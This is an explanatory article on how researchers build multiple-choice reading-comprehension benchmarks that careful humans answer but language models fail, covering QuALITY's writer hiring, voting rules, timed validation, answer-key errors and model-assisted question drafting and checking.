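# Building reading-comprehension tests that people can answer and language models fail

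## What such a test is for and what it must satisfy

A reading-comprehension test gives a person or a computer program a text, asks questions about it and counts the right answers. Researchers borrowed the idea from schools. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) trace the data-driven form of this work in *SQuAD* to 1999, when a research group assembled 600 reading questions at third- to sixth-grade level. The programs that now take these tests are language models, which learn from very large amounts of text to predict and produce words. Some test builders want questions that a careful human reader answers almost without error but that the models of the day often get wrong. A made-up example, much shorter than anything in a real test, shows the kind of question they want.

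> Marta had promised her brother the blue boat if he painted the whole hull before the regatta. On Friday evening he went to bed with one side still bare wood. On Saturday morning their mother asked whether the hull was finished. Marta said that the paint had dried overnight, and gave him the key to the boathouse. He rowed out with the bare side turned away from the jetty.

Why did Marta give her brother the key?

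- A. He had finished the job in time.
- B. She let him have the boat although he had not earned it.
- C. She had finished the hull herself during the night.
- D. Their mother had promised him the boat before the regatta.

A careful reader picks B. One side of the hull was bare on Friday and still bare when the boat left on Saturday, so nobody had painted it, and Marta's remark about drying paint was a cover story. Someone who skims for ten seconds notices the promise, the word "finished", the dry paint and the key, and picks A, because such stories usually go that way. A program that matches words picks D because it is the only option whose words, all ten of them, occur in the passage. In *QuALITY*, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) tried this rule on their own test, which uses passages of about 5,000 tokens (words and pieces of words). Choosing the option that shared the most words with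 the passage gave 26.6% correct, compared with 25% for blind guessing.

The passage is the text a question is about, whether a paragraph or a whole book. The answer key, which researchers also call the gold label, is the option that counts as correct, here B. The distractors, here A, C and D, are wrong options written to look right.

### Two requirements

People who read the passage carefully must agree on one answer, and current models must often miss it. *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol* (Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues, 2021) similarly explains that models were solving the existing tests, so researchers wanted harder questions that people could still answer reliably.

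It is easy to write questions that readers agree on, or questions that models fail, if nothing else matters. Everybody can say what colour the boat was, but so can every model. If the last sentence of the boat passage is deleted, C becomes a fair answer, because Marta may have painted the bare side in the night and the paint may really have dried. Readers now split between B and C. If the key is still B, a model that picks C scores zero for a sensible reading, and the question looks hard. A question can also defeat models by making no sense. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) reports one from SQuAD 2.0, "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?" A crowdworker had made an ordinary question unanswerable by changing "is" to "isn't".

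A builder can't tell from a model's wrong answer alone whether the model misread the passage or the question was faulty. Keeping only the questions a model misses therefore collects faulty ones too, and their share grows as models improve. Suppose 5 of 100 draft questions have a wrong answer key, and a model answers 80% of the sound questions correctly and matches the wrong keys a quarter of the time. It misses 19 sound questions and about 4 faulty ones, so about one in six of the questions kept is faulty. If the model instead answers 95% of the sound questions correctly, it misses about 5 sound questions and 4 faulty ones, and the faulty share rises to 44%.

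Older tests had a similar problem. Vendrow and colleagues rechecked samples from fifteen popular benchmarks (standard tests on which researchers compare models), using the leading models of January 2025. On most of the fifteen, over half of what looked like model failures came from wrong or ambiguous answer keys. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, distinguish three causes of bad keys. An annotator can be careless, the instructions can leave the right label unclear, or competent readers can honestly disagree about what the text means. More checking helps with carelessness, and better instructions help with unclear labels. Honest disagreement is harder to remove, because the subtle inferences that models get wrong are often the ones people disagree about too.

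Nangia and colleagues found direct evidence of that link. They randomly assigned crowdworkers to different ways of writing questions, and compared an ordinary writing task with one in which experts trained the writers and graded their work over several rounds. Ten people then answered a sample from each set. The expert-trained writers produced harder questions. RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, got 80.6% of them right, against 87.2% of the ordinary ones. But human accuracy also fell, from 95.9% to 92.8%, and the share of questions on which all ten people agreed fell from 71% to 58%. Some of the added difficulty was therefore ambiguity, but not all of it. On the questions with unanimous answers, people scored 13.9 points higher than RoBERTa in the expert-trained set and 7.0 points higher in the ordinary one. Discarding the disputed questions removed much of the data but made the difference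 between the sets clearer.

"Current models" also means something different each year. In 2021, the best model that Pang and colleagues tried on QuALITY got 55.4%, against 93.5% for people. By late 2026, it had become hard to find text questions of any kind that ordinary people answer correctly and leading models do not. SimpleBench, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning and trick questions, was designed to collect them. Its human baseline, from only nine people, is 83.7%, and Claude Fable reached 81.9%. The statement on its site that people beat every model tested has since been struck out. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gathered 544 text and image prompts that people find simple, and the top five models answered 96% to 98% of them correctly on a single try. Most of the wrong answers involved pictures. Neither is a reading test, but both suggest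 how few questions of this kind are left for a test builder to find.

### Why builders wanted such tests

The large reading tests of the 2010s soon stopped being hard for language models. SQuAD appeared in June 2016 with over 100,000 questions on Wikipedia paragraphs. Rajpurkar and colleagues reported F1 scores of 86.8 for people and 51.0 for their best model. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and gives part credit when an answer shares words with the reference. In October 2018, *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) reported 93.2 on a revised version, for which *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) gives a human score of 91.2. *RACE* (Lai, Xie and colleagues, 2017) is a set of nearly 100,000 four-option questions from English exams for Chinese schoolchildren. At its release, the best model got 44.1% and crowdworkers got 73.3%. The researchers judged 94.5% of the questions valid and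 treated that as the ceiling. About two and a half years later, *ALBERT* (2019) reported 89.4%.

Scores like these lead to what researchers call saturation, where the best models score so high that the test no longer separates them. Beating the human score does not by itself saturate a test, since two models can both do so and still differ clearly from each other. But improvements get harder to detect as scores approach 100%. Bowman and Dahl work out that a few thousand questions are enough to detect a rise from 80% to 81%, while a rise from 98% to 98.1%, which removes the same share of the remaining errors, takes about a hundred times as many. High scores also did not mean that the models could read. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, point out that models with better-than-human scores still failed simple examples outside the test. A test builder in 2021 therefore had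 reason to want harder questions, both to tell models apart again and to expose weaknesses that the old tests missed. Saturation remains a problem. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, compared the spread among the top five models with the expected statistical noise on 60 benchmarks and found 29 of them highly saturated.

### Scoring, and the case for multiple choice

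Scoring a multiple-choice test takes no judgement, because an answer counts as right if it matches the key, and accuracy is the share of right answers. With four options, blind guessing gets 25% right on average, so a middling score should be read against that chance level rather than zero. If a model solves a share *p* of the questions and guesses evenly on the rest, its accuracy is *p* + (1 − *p*)/4. The 55.4% on QuALITY then corresponds to solving about 41% of the questions. This is only a rough estimate, because real models seldom guess evenly and a good distractor can pull them below chance.

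Builders care most about the human-model gap, which is human accuracy minus model accuracy on the same questions, in percentage points. For QuALITY in 2021 it was 93.5 − 55.4 = 38.1 points. The gap can also be negative, as it was on *LongBench v2* (2024), a test of 503 four-option questions on long documents. Human experts with 15 minutes per question got 53.7% and OpenAI's o1-preview got 57.7%, a gap of −4.0. The people in these two comparisons worked under very different conditions, and a gap means little unless the reader knows those conditions.

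The alternative is to let the model answer in its own words, which is closer to how people use language models, but these answers are hard to mark. To the question about the boat, a reader might reply "she felt sorry for him", "to be kind" or "she let him off", and no list of acceptable replies would be complete. Automatic measures that count shared words do badly here because "she let him off" and "she did not let him off" overlap almost entirely. Pang and colleagues chose multiple choice because they doubted that the usual overlap measures could tell good answers from bad. Vendrow and colleagues sampled 750 questions from three reading tests that have no answer options (SQuAD 2.0, HotpotQA and DROP) and had to discard 193, largely because the questions were so open that nobody could list every valid response.

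SQuAD is a compromise in which every answer must be a stretch of the passage. This makes marking easier but limits what one can ask. For example, one can't ask why Marta handed over the key, because no stretch of the boat passage gives the reason. Lai and colleagues complained that tests of this type let a program find many answers by searching for matching words. Their exam questions include some that the format rules out, such as choosing the best title for a passage.

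Multiple choice also works better for shades of meaning. Bowman and Dahl note that a question can be fair even if its right answer is debatable, as long as every other option is plainly wrong, because a competent reader will still choose the debatable one. A reader could dispute B in the boat question (perhaps a half-painted hull is enough to earn a boat) and still see that A, C and D contradict the text. This matters a great deal for questions about motives and feelings, because free-text answers to them would have no agreed wording.

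The case for multiple choice has weakened since 2021. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) argue that picking out a right answer is easier than producing one, and that the options themselves give answers away. They trained a small model on the options alone, without the questions, and it scored 41% on MMLU-Pro, a ten-option test of academic knowledge where chance is 10%. They propose hiding the options, letting the model write freely, and having another language model check the reply against a reference answer. On mathematics problems, such checks by even a small model agreed almost perfectly with the true marks (0.97 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), while multiple-choice results agreed poorly (0.26).

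So free answers are no longer too hard to mark at scale. But the method needs questions specific enough to have essentially one answer, and Chandak and colleagues tested it on mathematics, science and general academic questions, not on the interpretation of stories. Options are still useful for questions such as "what is the best title?" or "how does she feel about the crew?", where a single reference answer is not enough. Free answers also do not seem to keep a test useful for longer. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between 28 benchmarks with fixed options and 31 with open answers.

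### The stages of construction

The steps and their order vary between tests. The list below follows QuALITY for the human stages and adds the model filter used in other tests.

1. Choosing passages removes texts too short to support a question that needs wide reading; QuALITY's minimum was 2,000 tokens.
2. Writing questions and distractors under instructions removes the easiest giveaways, such as a right answer that copies the passage word for word.
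3. Timed validation, in which people answer with only seconds or minutes of access to the passage, removes from the hard set the questions that skimming or a keyword search can solve.
4. Untimed validation, in which people read the whole passage, answer, and say whether the question has one right answer, removes ambiguous and unanswerable questions and settles the key; in QuALITY 6,737 of 7,620 questions survived it.
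5. Adversarial filtering removes questions that one or more chosen models already answer correctly, a step QuALITY's builders left out because models did so badly on their questions that the errors would have told writers little.
6. A question-only baseline, a model's accuracy when it sees the question and options but not the passage, exposes questions that need no reading, which the builder can then remove or report.
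7. Measuring the human-model gap with new readers, who had no part in setting the key, removes the circularity of marking people against their own votes.

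## Getting hard questions written and fixing the answer key

Many test builders buy their questions from crowdworkers, people who do short paid tasks through an online marketplace. Workers paid by the question earn most by writing fast, and the fastest questions to write ask for a fact stated in a single sentence of the passage. By 2021 researchers had proposed several ways to get better questions from crowdworkers. Nangia and colleagues knew of no direct comparison of these methods, so they ran one as a randomized trial on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a large crowdwork marketplace.

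### A randomized trial of four writing protocols

To enter the trial, workers needed at least 1,000 approved tasks on the site and an approval rate of 98%. All of them did the same basic job. They read a short passage and wrote two questions about it, each with four options. The instructions asked for exactly one correct answer, little overlap between the wording of the options and the passage, and distractors that would look right to someone who had not read carefully. Chance decided which of four protocols a worker followed:

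- Baseline workers did only the writing task.
- Justification workers also wrote one to three sentences on the reasoning their question needed and what made it hard.
- Expert workers took a tutorial and then wrote in three small practice rounds. After each round three experts graded at least four of each worker's questions, the workers got feedback, and the top 80% went on.
- Crowd workers went through the same tutorial and rounds, but after the first round the best fifth of the workers took over the grading.

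The graders judged whether a question was answerable and unambiguous, how closely someone would have to read to answer it, how creative it was, and whether its distractors were good. Workers received feedback that compared them with the average and showed them their best, worst and ambiguous questions. Of the 150 people who finished the tutorial, a fifth reached the final round. By then, each of them had earned about $120 for six or seven hours of training.

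Each protocol yielded about 1,500 questions. Ten readers answered a random 500 from each, and removing invalid questions left between 464 and 482 in each sample. The table gives the human-model gap on these samples for RoBERTa and for UnifiedQA, a stronger model trained on 15 question-answering datasets. "Unanimous" means that all ten readers chose the same option.

| Protocol | Questions | Cost per question | Unanimous | RoBERTa gap, all | RoBERTa gap, unanimous | UnifiedQA gap, all | UnifiedQA gap, unanimous |
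|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1,558 | $1.75 | 71% | 8.7 | 7.0 | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| Justification | 1,534 | $2.00 | 65% | 8.9 | 5.5 | 4.7 | 2.9 |
| Crowd | 1,600 | $5.00 | 59% | 11.3 | 9.7 | 4.3 | 1.4 |
| Expert | 1,580 | $3.76 | 58% | 12.2 | 13.9 | 3.0 | 6.7 |

Written justifications did not help. The gaps on unanimous questions were no larger than in the baseline. Of the 100 justifications the researchers read, 48 were copies or near-copies of others, and nearly all of those were empty ("Good and deep knowledge is needed to answer this question"). The rest were much better and often discussed particular distractors. Nobody had paid the workers for good explanations, and the trial did not include stricter screening, so justifications might still work alongside it.

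Crowd feedback cost the most and had mixed results. Its questions were harder for RoBERTa than the baseline ones, but UnifiedQA got 97.1% of the unanimous ones right, slightly more than in the baseline. The grading was probably the weak point. Experts' grades had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.65 and crowdworkers' grades 0.33, on a scale of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Nangia and colleagues also estimated each question's difficulty from the answers of 90 versions of language models. In the crowd protocol, difficulty rose most between the first and second practice rounds, the only point at which experts had done the grading.

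Expert feedback produced the hardest questions by most measures, and on unanimous questions it roughly doubled the gap between human and model accuracy for both models. Across the whole ten-reader sample, though, the gap for UnifiedQA, the stronger model, was 3.0 points, compared with 3.3 for the baseline. Questions from expert-trained writers lowered accuracy by similar amounts relative to the baseline, 2.7 points for UnifiedQA and 3.1 for the human majority.

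The published figures imply that on the 193 expert-protocol questions that were not unanimous, UnifiedQA matched the key about 86% of the time and the human majority about 84%. Some of these questions may have had doubtful keys and others may have been too hard for paid readers, but as a group they added nothing to the gap between people and the model. "Expert feedback widens the gap" is therefore too broad a conclusion. Expert feedback produces more questions that are both sound and hard, but also more that readers dispute, and a builder needs many readers to separate the two. The error counts are also small. UnifiedQA made about 20 errors on the 271 unanimous expert-protocol questions, against about 13 on 340 for the baseline, a difference that chance could almost account for. The difference for RoBERTa, about 40 errors against 27, is more secure.

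The same counts give a rough price for a useful question, meaning one that all ten readers agree on and RoBERTa gets wrong. Counting only what the writers earned, it is about $33 in the baseline and $47 in the expert protocol. Ten readers add $3.75 to every question, however, and with that included the figures become $102 and $95. Trained writers pay off because the checking is expensive and fewer of their questions waste it. The training is also a one-time cost. After it, an expert-protocol question costs the same $1.75 as any other, so a larger set would favour the trained writers more. (The $3.76 leaves out the experts' own time, about half an hour per worker; with that added it is $4.23.)

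Trained writers differed from the baseline mostly in their answer options, which averaged 9.1 words. Baseline options averaged 3.7, and many were one or two words copied from the passage. The trained writers asked more "why" questions and fewer "who" or "when" questions, but 15% of their questions were generic ones such as "What is the main point of the passage?", compared with 3% in the baseline. Nangia and colleagues suggest that the difficulty comes more from subtle options than from original questions. But they estimate that the questions were clearly easier than those in two earlier tests, CosmosQA and QuAIL, whose builders had directed writers toward particular kinds of reasoning, such as reasoning about cause or the order of events.

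The trial can't separate the effect of the experts' teaching from the effect of selecting writers, because the protocol involved both instructing writers and dismissing the weaker ones.

### How QuALITY's builders hired and paid writers

The same group at New York University built QuALITY and put more effort into selecting question writers. Instead of training crowdworkers, they advertised on Upwork, a site for freelancers, for people to write college-level reading questions, and invited teachers and writers to apply. Of 169 applicants, 37 did a paid trial of about two hours, studying ten annotated examples and then writing ten questions on a new passage. Three of the researchers marked each trial, checking that the answers labelled correct were right, that the questions were unambiguous, and that answering them required reading more than a few sentences of the passage.

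The builders hired 22 writers. Fifteen had degrees in English, literature, philosophy, creative writing or education, eleven had taught English or literature at high school or college, and two wrote novels. Two writers worked separately on each passage and wrote ten questions each, which gave twenty questions per passage before filtering. The builders suggested themes to writers who were short of ideas, including characters' motives, causes and consequences, and what would have happened if a character had chosen differently. Writers could skip a passage they found too technical or "much too boring".

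Pang and colleagues paid $12.50 per passage and a bonus of $1.20 for each question that met three conditions:

1. Most untimed readers chose the option that the writer had marked as correct.
2. Most untimed readers rated the question answerable and unambiguous.
3. Most timed readers, who had the passage in front of them for less than a minute, got it wrong.

Because the bonus depended on both conditions, writers earned it only for questions that were hard in a hurry and clear on a careful reading. If the untimed readers hadn't needed to agree, writers could have earned it with vague questions, since hurried readers also miss questions that have no answer. Writers could also have asked something easy, such as what colour the boat was, if they hadn't needed to defeat the timed readers. Without the last sentence of its passage, the boat question would still fool hurried readers, but careful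 readers would disagree about the answer, and the writer would probably get no bonus.

A writer's pay for a passage nearly doubled, to $24.50, if all ten questions qualified. On average 4.2 qualified, and a writer earned $17.54 for about 50 minutes' work. Between the three rounds of writing, the builders told each writer which distractors had tempted readers most and how much of the passage readers had needed to answer the questions. They dropped a writer if fewer than 40% of the writer's questions met all three conditions and fewer than 75% met the first two. This happened twice.

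A weakness of the scheme is that it requires only a bare majority, so a question on which two of five careful readers dissent earns the same $1.20 as one on which all five agree. A writer who has learned to make distractors very close to the right answer has no financial reason to aim for wider agreement.

The choice of passages limited what even good writers could do. Most passages were science fiction stories from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books, and the rest were magazine articles and other nonfiction. Pang and colleagues also tried Switchboard, a collection of transcribed telephone conversations, but after twelve transcripts they threw out all the questions because writers complained that they couldn't find anything difficult to ask. The calls were short and dealt with everyday topics, without plot twists or complicated arguments. The writers' experience, which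 came from working with long texts, is somewhat at odds with a later finding from short passages that the source of a passage hardly affects how difficult its questions are.

### Untimed validation in QuALITY

A writer's label is only one person's opinion of the right answer, so the researchers recruited readers on Mechanical Turk to check it. Candidates first took a qualification test, in which they read a passage of about 3,000 words and answered ten questions, two of them deliberately ambiguous. To pass, they could miss at most one of the clear questions, and they had to flag at least one of the ambiguous ones and mark at least half of the clear ones as clear. Of 148 candidates, 45 passed. The researchers had written or reviewed all the questions meant to be clear themselves, but one of them turned out to be ambiguous, an early sign of how hard ambiguity is to spot.

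Qualified readers then read one passage at a time in full and answered all twenty questions about it. After each question, they judged whether it had a single best answer, had two or more equally good ones, or was unclear or unrelated to the passage. They also rated how much of the passage a person would need to answer it, from a sentence or two up to most of it, and chose the best distractor. Only the first judgment affected whether a question stayed in the test. The other two went into the feedback for writers, and readers agreed on them only slightly more often than chance (median alphas of 0.12 and 0.21, against 0.71 for the reading questions).

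A sitting took 50 to 60 minutes and paid $6.50, plus 50 cents for each question on which the reader matched the majority on both the answer and the ambiguity rating. The bonus, $8.13 on average, gave people a reason to read carefully, but it also discouraged them from reporting ambiguity. Readers rated questions as clear more than nine times in ten, so someone who saw a second possible answer had a better chance of earning the 50 cents by rating the question clear anyway.

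Three readers answered each question in the training portion of the dataset, which developers use to teach models, and five answered each question in the portions used for testing. Pang and colleagues counted the writer's label as one more vote and made an answer the key only if it received more than half of the votes. With three readers, an answer needed three of the four votes, so either two readers had to agree with the writer or all three had to agree on a different answer. With five readers, it needed four of the six votes. Pang and colleagues dropped questions without a majority answer, and also those that most readers rated ambiguous or unanswerable. The final key differed from the writer's label for 274 questions, or about 4%. Of the 7,620 questions, 6,737 remained.

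The builders also had to guard against careless readers. When a reader disagreed with the writers on at least 40% of a passage's questions, the builders gave the passage to another reader and replaced the first reader's answers. They dismissed eleven readers whose accuracy in a round fell below 75% and replaced their answers too. This is a sensible way to catch people who click at random, but it uses the writers' labels to judge the readers who are supposed to be checking those labels. If a passage supports two readings, this can discard some of the answers that disagree with the writers. Ten passages kept failing the 40% check no matter how many new readers tried them, and for those the builders kept every answer.

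The whole process, including questions later discarded, cost $9.10 per question. Writing accounted for about $2.10 of that. Each untimed reader cost about 73 cents per question, or $2.19 for three readers and $3.66 for five. The five timed readers together cost about $1.80. Checking a question therefore cost at least about twice as much as writing it, even though the writers earned a higher hourly rate than the readers.

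### How a bad key gets through

An answer key can be wrong for a sound question, or the question itself can be so flawed that no key would be right. Vendrow and colleagues give an example of each from SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems. In one, Jake brings 6 balloons to the park and buys 3 more there. The question is how many he brought, and the key is 9. In the other, a grasshopper jumps 2 inches farther than "the grasshopper", and the reader must say how far the frog jumped. Several independent readers would catch the first error, because nearly all of them would answer 6. They might well miss the second, because it is easy to guess what the writer meant, and a reader who guesses correctly will give the same answer as the key.

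The best evidence on what QuALITY's validation missed comes from *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), in which people debated QuALITY questions in front of a judge who had not read the story. The experiment used only questions that most timed readers had failed and on which every untimed reader had chosen the keyed answer, so these keys were the best supported in the dataset. After each debate, the debaters, who had searched the story for evidence, rated whether the key was correct. They called it completely arguable in 10% of ratings, probably wrong in 1%, and definitely wrong in 2%.

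About one rating in eight therefore cast doubt on a key that three or five careful readers had endorsed unanimously. That figure should not be applied to QuALITY as a whole, because the questions came from the hard half of the dataset and the experimenters had left out any that a sentence or two of context could settle. Some of the raters had also just spent an hour or more defending the other option. But they had read to find the best case for a rival answer, which ordinary validators do not set out to do.

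Adding readers catches more ambiguous questions only if the builder also requires more agreement. Suppose half of all careful readers would choose B and half would choose C. Under QuALITY's voting rule, the question still receives a key 62.5% of the time with three readers and 68.75% of the time with five. The extra readers make the problem slightly worse because some majority is easy to reach. The ambiguity ratings remove some of these questions, but only if readers notice that the answer they did not choose is also plausible. If the builder keeps only questions on which all readers agree, the ambiguous question passes 25% of the time with three readers, about 6% with five and 0.2% with ten.

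Adding more voters corrects individual carelessness well but shared misreadings slowly, and a test full of tempting distractors produces many shared misreadings. Suppose the text supports B, but the writer and 40% of paid readers choose A. The wrong key survives the vote 35% of the time with three readers, 32% with five and 25% with eleven.

The trial of writing protocols by Nangia and colleagues measured how often a second group of readers would dispute the answer key. In samples where ten people read each question, they set the key from four readers and the writer, then compared it with the majority answer of the other six. The two differed on 4.1% of the baseline questions and 7.2% of those by expert-trained writers, the hardest set. Some of those differences were surely mistakes by the six, but they would still have brought the key into dispute.

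Users of QuALITY have since added their own checks. For another set of debate experiments, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) used a stricter version of the HARD subset, keeping only questions that met several conditions, including a match between the writer's label and the voted key. The researchers also read each question with its options to check that it made sense before showing it to human judges.

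### Drafting and checking with models

In 2021, the best language model answered little more than half of QuALITY's questions correctly, so its disagreement with the answer key was almost no evidence that the key was wrong. Models have since become good enough to write questions and dispute answers, which has changed the work people do when building a test.

*LongBench Pro* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used models to draft its questions. The test has 1,500 items in English and Chinese on documents of 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. For each document, models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted three candidate questions, each with an answer, an explanation of why the question fitted the task, and a worked solution that cited the text. A human annotator, who no longer had to search a long document for something to ask, checked the solution against the document for mistakes and rejected, repaired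 or accepted the question. A specialist then reviewed the accepted questions.

In a separate step to check the answer keys, five models answered each question. Two annotators independently checked every part of the existing answer, then searched the models' answers for correct parts it lacked. If either had a doubt, a specialist decided. In an audit of 300 finished items, 97.3% had fully correct answers. *SagaScale* (2026), a test built from full-length novels, reports that 95 of 100 sampled items were fully correct. An error rate of 3% to 5% matters little when the gap is 38 points, but a great deal when it is 5.

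To find out whether models had helped, Chen and colleagues built questions from 50 documents in three ways: people alone, models alone, and models drafting for people to check. Three experts scored the results for difficulty, correctness and other qualities, on a scale up to 1. The combined method scored 0.961, people alone 0.948 and models alone 0.896. Models alone wrote easier questions and sometimes invented answers. People alone had the least accurate answer keys because they left things out. The time they needed also rose steeply with document length, while the combined method's rose slowly.

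The saving in time is the firmer result, because the lead of 0.013 over people alone is small next to the spread of the scores, which was about 0.04 for both methods. The finding about omissions also doesn't carry over directly to a test like QuALITY. Many LongBench Pro tasks ask for a complete list, such as every clause in which two contracts conflict, and a tired reader will miss entries. The key to a multiple-choice question is a single letter, so the comparable human mistake is failing to notice that a second option is also defensible. A model's answer can help people catch that mistake if it happens to pick the second option and give reasons.

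*SATA-BENCH* (2025), whose questions can have several correct options, used models' answers in this way. At least two annotators reviewed each of 1,650 questions alongside the existing key and four models' answers. The builders hid the models' names so that annotators couldn't defer to a favourite. A third annotator settled disagreements. The review removed 47 questions as ambiguous or disputed and 46 for poor quality. QuALITY's readers, by contrast, answered without seeing anyone else's choice. Independent answers like theirs show how often people agree. Seeing rival answers alerts annotators to possibilities they would have missed, but may also steer them. A builder could collect independent answers first and show the rival answers afterwards.

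Models also help to decide which keys to recheck. A weak model that disagrees with a key is usually wrong, but a strong model's disagreement is a good reason to suspect the key, because a strong model misses few questions and faulty ones make up a larger share of them. *Stands to Reason* (2025) found this in datasets that ask whether a phrase is an idiom. Human annotators reviewed the cases in which a model's answer differed from the key. For the larger models, they judged a large share of those keys wrong or ambiguous, even though few labels were bad overall.

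*MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026) used the method to repair an existing test on long documents. Its corrections come from questions that one system answered confidently but scored zero on. This approach is efficient, but the overall error rate remains unknown because nobody checked a random sample. If the system gave the same wrong answer as the key, the question was never reviewed. The approach probably misses more errors when models also drafted the questions, since the drafter and the checker may misread a text in the same way.

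Letting models repair the wording is less promising. *BenchMarker* (2026) scored multiple-choice tests against 19 question-writing rules from education research. In the same study, GPT, Claude and Qwen models asked to fix the flaws in one popular test left some in place and often added new ones. Filtering out flawed questions can also reduce one flaw while making another more common. In GoldenSwag, a filtered version of an older test, the share of questions with more than one correct answer fell from 18% to 4%, but the share with grammatical mismatches between question and options rose from 68% to 79%. Such mismatches can give away the answer to someone who hasn't read the passage.

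Using a model to check an answer key is hardest on the questions a builder of these tests wants, those that people get right and models get wrong. On these questions, a strong model's answer will differ from the key even when the key is right, often with a fluent argument attached. An annotator who accepts that argument deletes a good question or replaces a right answer with a wrong one. Changing the key therefore requires proof from the text, not just a confident objection. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* followed this rule on about 95 questions that ask for counts or lists. A capable system's answers differed from the key, but nobody could prove the key wrong, so the paper kept the key's answers and recorded the disagreement.

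## Filtering with readers under a time limit

A question can have a sound answer key and still be too easy, because careful readers also agree on answers that anyone could find with a ten-second search. QuALITY used timed validation to catch such questions.

### Why people took the place of a model

Pang and colleagues described the method as adversarial data collection with people in place of models. Models did too badly to guide the writers, and filtering with an adversary model, whose failures decide which questions stay, would also have tied the test to that model. Bowman and Dahl explain that such a test leaves out whatever the adversary model already does well. A new model can then score higher by making different mistakes rather than fewer, because the questions that would have exposed its mistakes have been removed.

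Low model scores can't be the whole explanation, because the hurried readers scored low too. They got 48.2% of the writers' questions right, and the best model trained only on other reading questions later got 53.0% on QuALITY's test portion. It matters more whether a writer can see why someone failed. A writer can picture a person typing a character's name into the search box and write a question that this search won't answer. The failures of a 2021 model were much harder to picture. Most of the models that Pang and colleagues tried could take in only a few hundred words, so a separate program first picked out about 300 words of the passage that resembled the question. A wrong answer might mean that the program had picked the wrong sentences or that the model had misread the right ones.

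The builders deliberately had the hurried readers do something similar to that program. They reasoned that if a person can answer a question by skimming or by keyword search, the question doesn't require a broad understanding of the passage, and a model that works from extracts can probably answer it too. The time limit was therefore a substitute for this general way of answering questions rather than for any particular model.

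### The procedure

Each timed reader went through these steps:

1. The reader saw the question and its four options, in random order, without the passage. There was no time limit on this step.
2. The reader pressed a button, the passage appeared and a countdown started. For 40 seconds the reader could skim the passage or use the browser's search function.
3. The passage disappeared and the reader had 5 more seconds to choose an option. Readers could also answer earlier.
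4. If the time ran out, the page moved on without an answer, and the builders scored the question as wrong for that reader.

The average passage takes about 25 minutes to read, so 40 seconds of ordinary reading covers less than 3% of it. Five people answered each question under the time limit. Questions that passed untimed validation went into the HARD subset if at least three of the five people failed them, and into the EASY subset otherwise. Of the 6,737 questions, 3,360 are HARD.

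Readers worked through ten questions at a time, each about a different passage. They earned $2.25 per set plus 20 cents per correct answer, which came to about $17 an hour. According to the instructions, wrong answers carried no penalty and an educated guess was better than a blank.

A low score could mean that the readers weren't trying, so the builders wrote one of the ten questions themselves as a check. These catch questions were easy to answer in 45 seconds. Some were about who had spoken a certain line, which a single search would find, and others had three plainly improbable options. Readers got 83.8% of them right. The builders removed anyone who scored below 50% in a round. They removed two people, both of whom had also done too badly in untimed validation. So the readers were making an effort, and the time limit was usually long enough when the answer was easy to find.

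Two details of the procedure affect the label. First, a blank counts the same as a wrong choice, although only a wrong choice shows that a distractor worked. Second, some readers had already seen the passage when they answered a question about it. Each passage had 20 questions, and five timed readers attempted each question, for a total of 100 attempts. Only 45 people had qualified for the work, so on average each of them saw the same passage more than twice.

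### Practice and luck

Timed readers' average accuracy rose from 39.5% in the first of six rounds to 58.4% in the last. If they guessed at random whenever they couldn't find an answer, the share of questions they could answer without guessing rose from about 19% to about 45%. Pang and colleagues think that readers developed better ways of searching, but other things changed too. The builders raised the pay after the first round and dismissed careless readers, mostly early on, and a second group of writers joined partway through. However, all the writers were paid to write questions that timed readers would get wrong and received feedback on how to do it, which should have lowered accuracy.

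The rule for the HARD label stayed the same while the readers got better, so the label became harder to earn. A simple calculation gives an idea of how much. Suppose that all questions in a round are equally hard and that each reader independently has a chance *p* of answering correctly. A question is HARD if none, one or two of the five readers succeed:

P(HARD) = (1 − *p*)⁵ + 5*p*(1 − *p*)⁴ + 10*p*²(1 − *p*)³

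For the first round, with *p* = 0.395, the three terms are 0.081, 0.265 and 0.346, which add up to 69%. For the last round, with *p* = 0.584, they are 0.012, 0.087 and 0.246, which add up to 35%. The table also includes two other cases and a stricter rule under which at most one reader may succeed.

| Chance that each reader is right | HARD if at most two succeed | HARD if at most one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
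| 25% (blind guessing) | 90% | 63% |
| 39.5% (first round) | 69% | 35% |
| 58.4% (last round) | 35% | 10% |
| 80% | 6% | 1% |

On these assumptions, a question was twice as likely to be HARD in the first round as in the last. The writers' bonus depended on the same rule, so their chance of earning it on a given question also halved, for reasons they couldn't control.

Real questions differ in difficulty, which can make the drift smaller. Suppose half the questions in both rounds were impossible to answer in 40 seconds, so readers could only guess, and all the improvement came on the other half. The HARD share would then fall from 66% to 45%.

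A label based on five readers depends partly on luck, as the table's first row shows. When all five can only guess, three or more are right about 10% of the time, and the question is labelled EASY. Using fifteen readers would reduce this to about 2%, but would raise the cost of the timed check from $1.80 to about $5.40 per question. The stricter rule adds no cost and keeps out nearly all the questions that most hurried readers can answer, but it also loses more than a third of those on which they can only guess. Pang and colleagues released all five timed answers and the batch for each training and development question, so anyone can try the rule on those. They did not release this data for the test questions.

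A builder who repeats the method could include the same few ordinary questions in every round, each time with readers who haven't seen them. Any change in the scores on those questions would then have to come from the readers.

### Wider reading or better distractors

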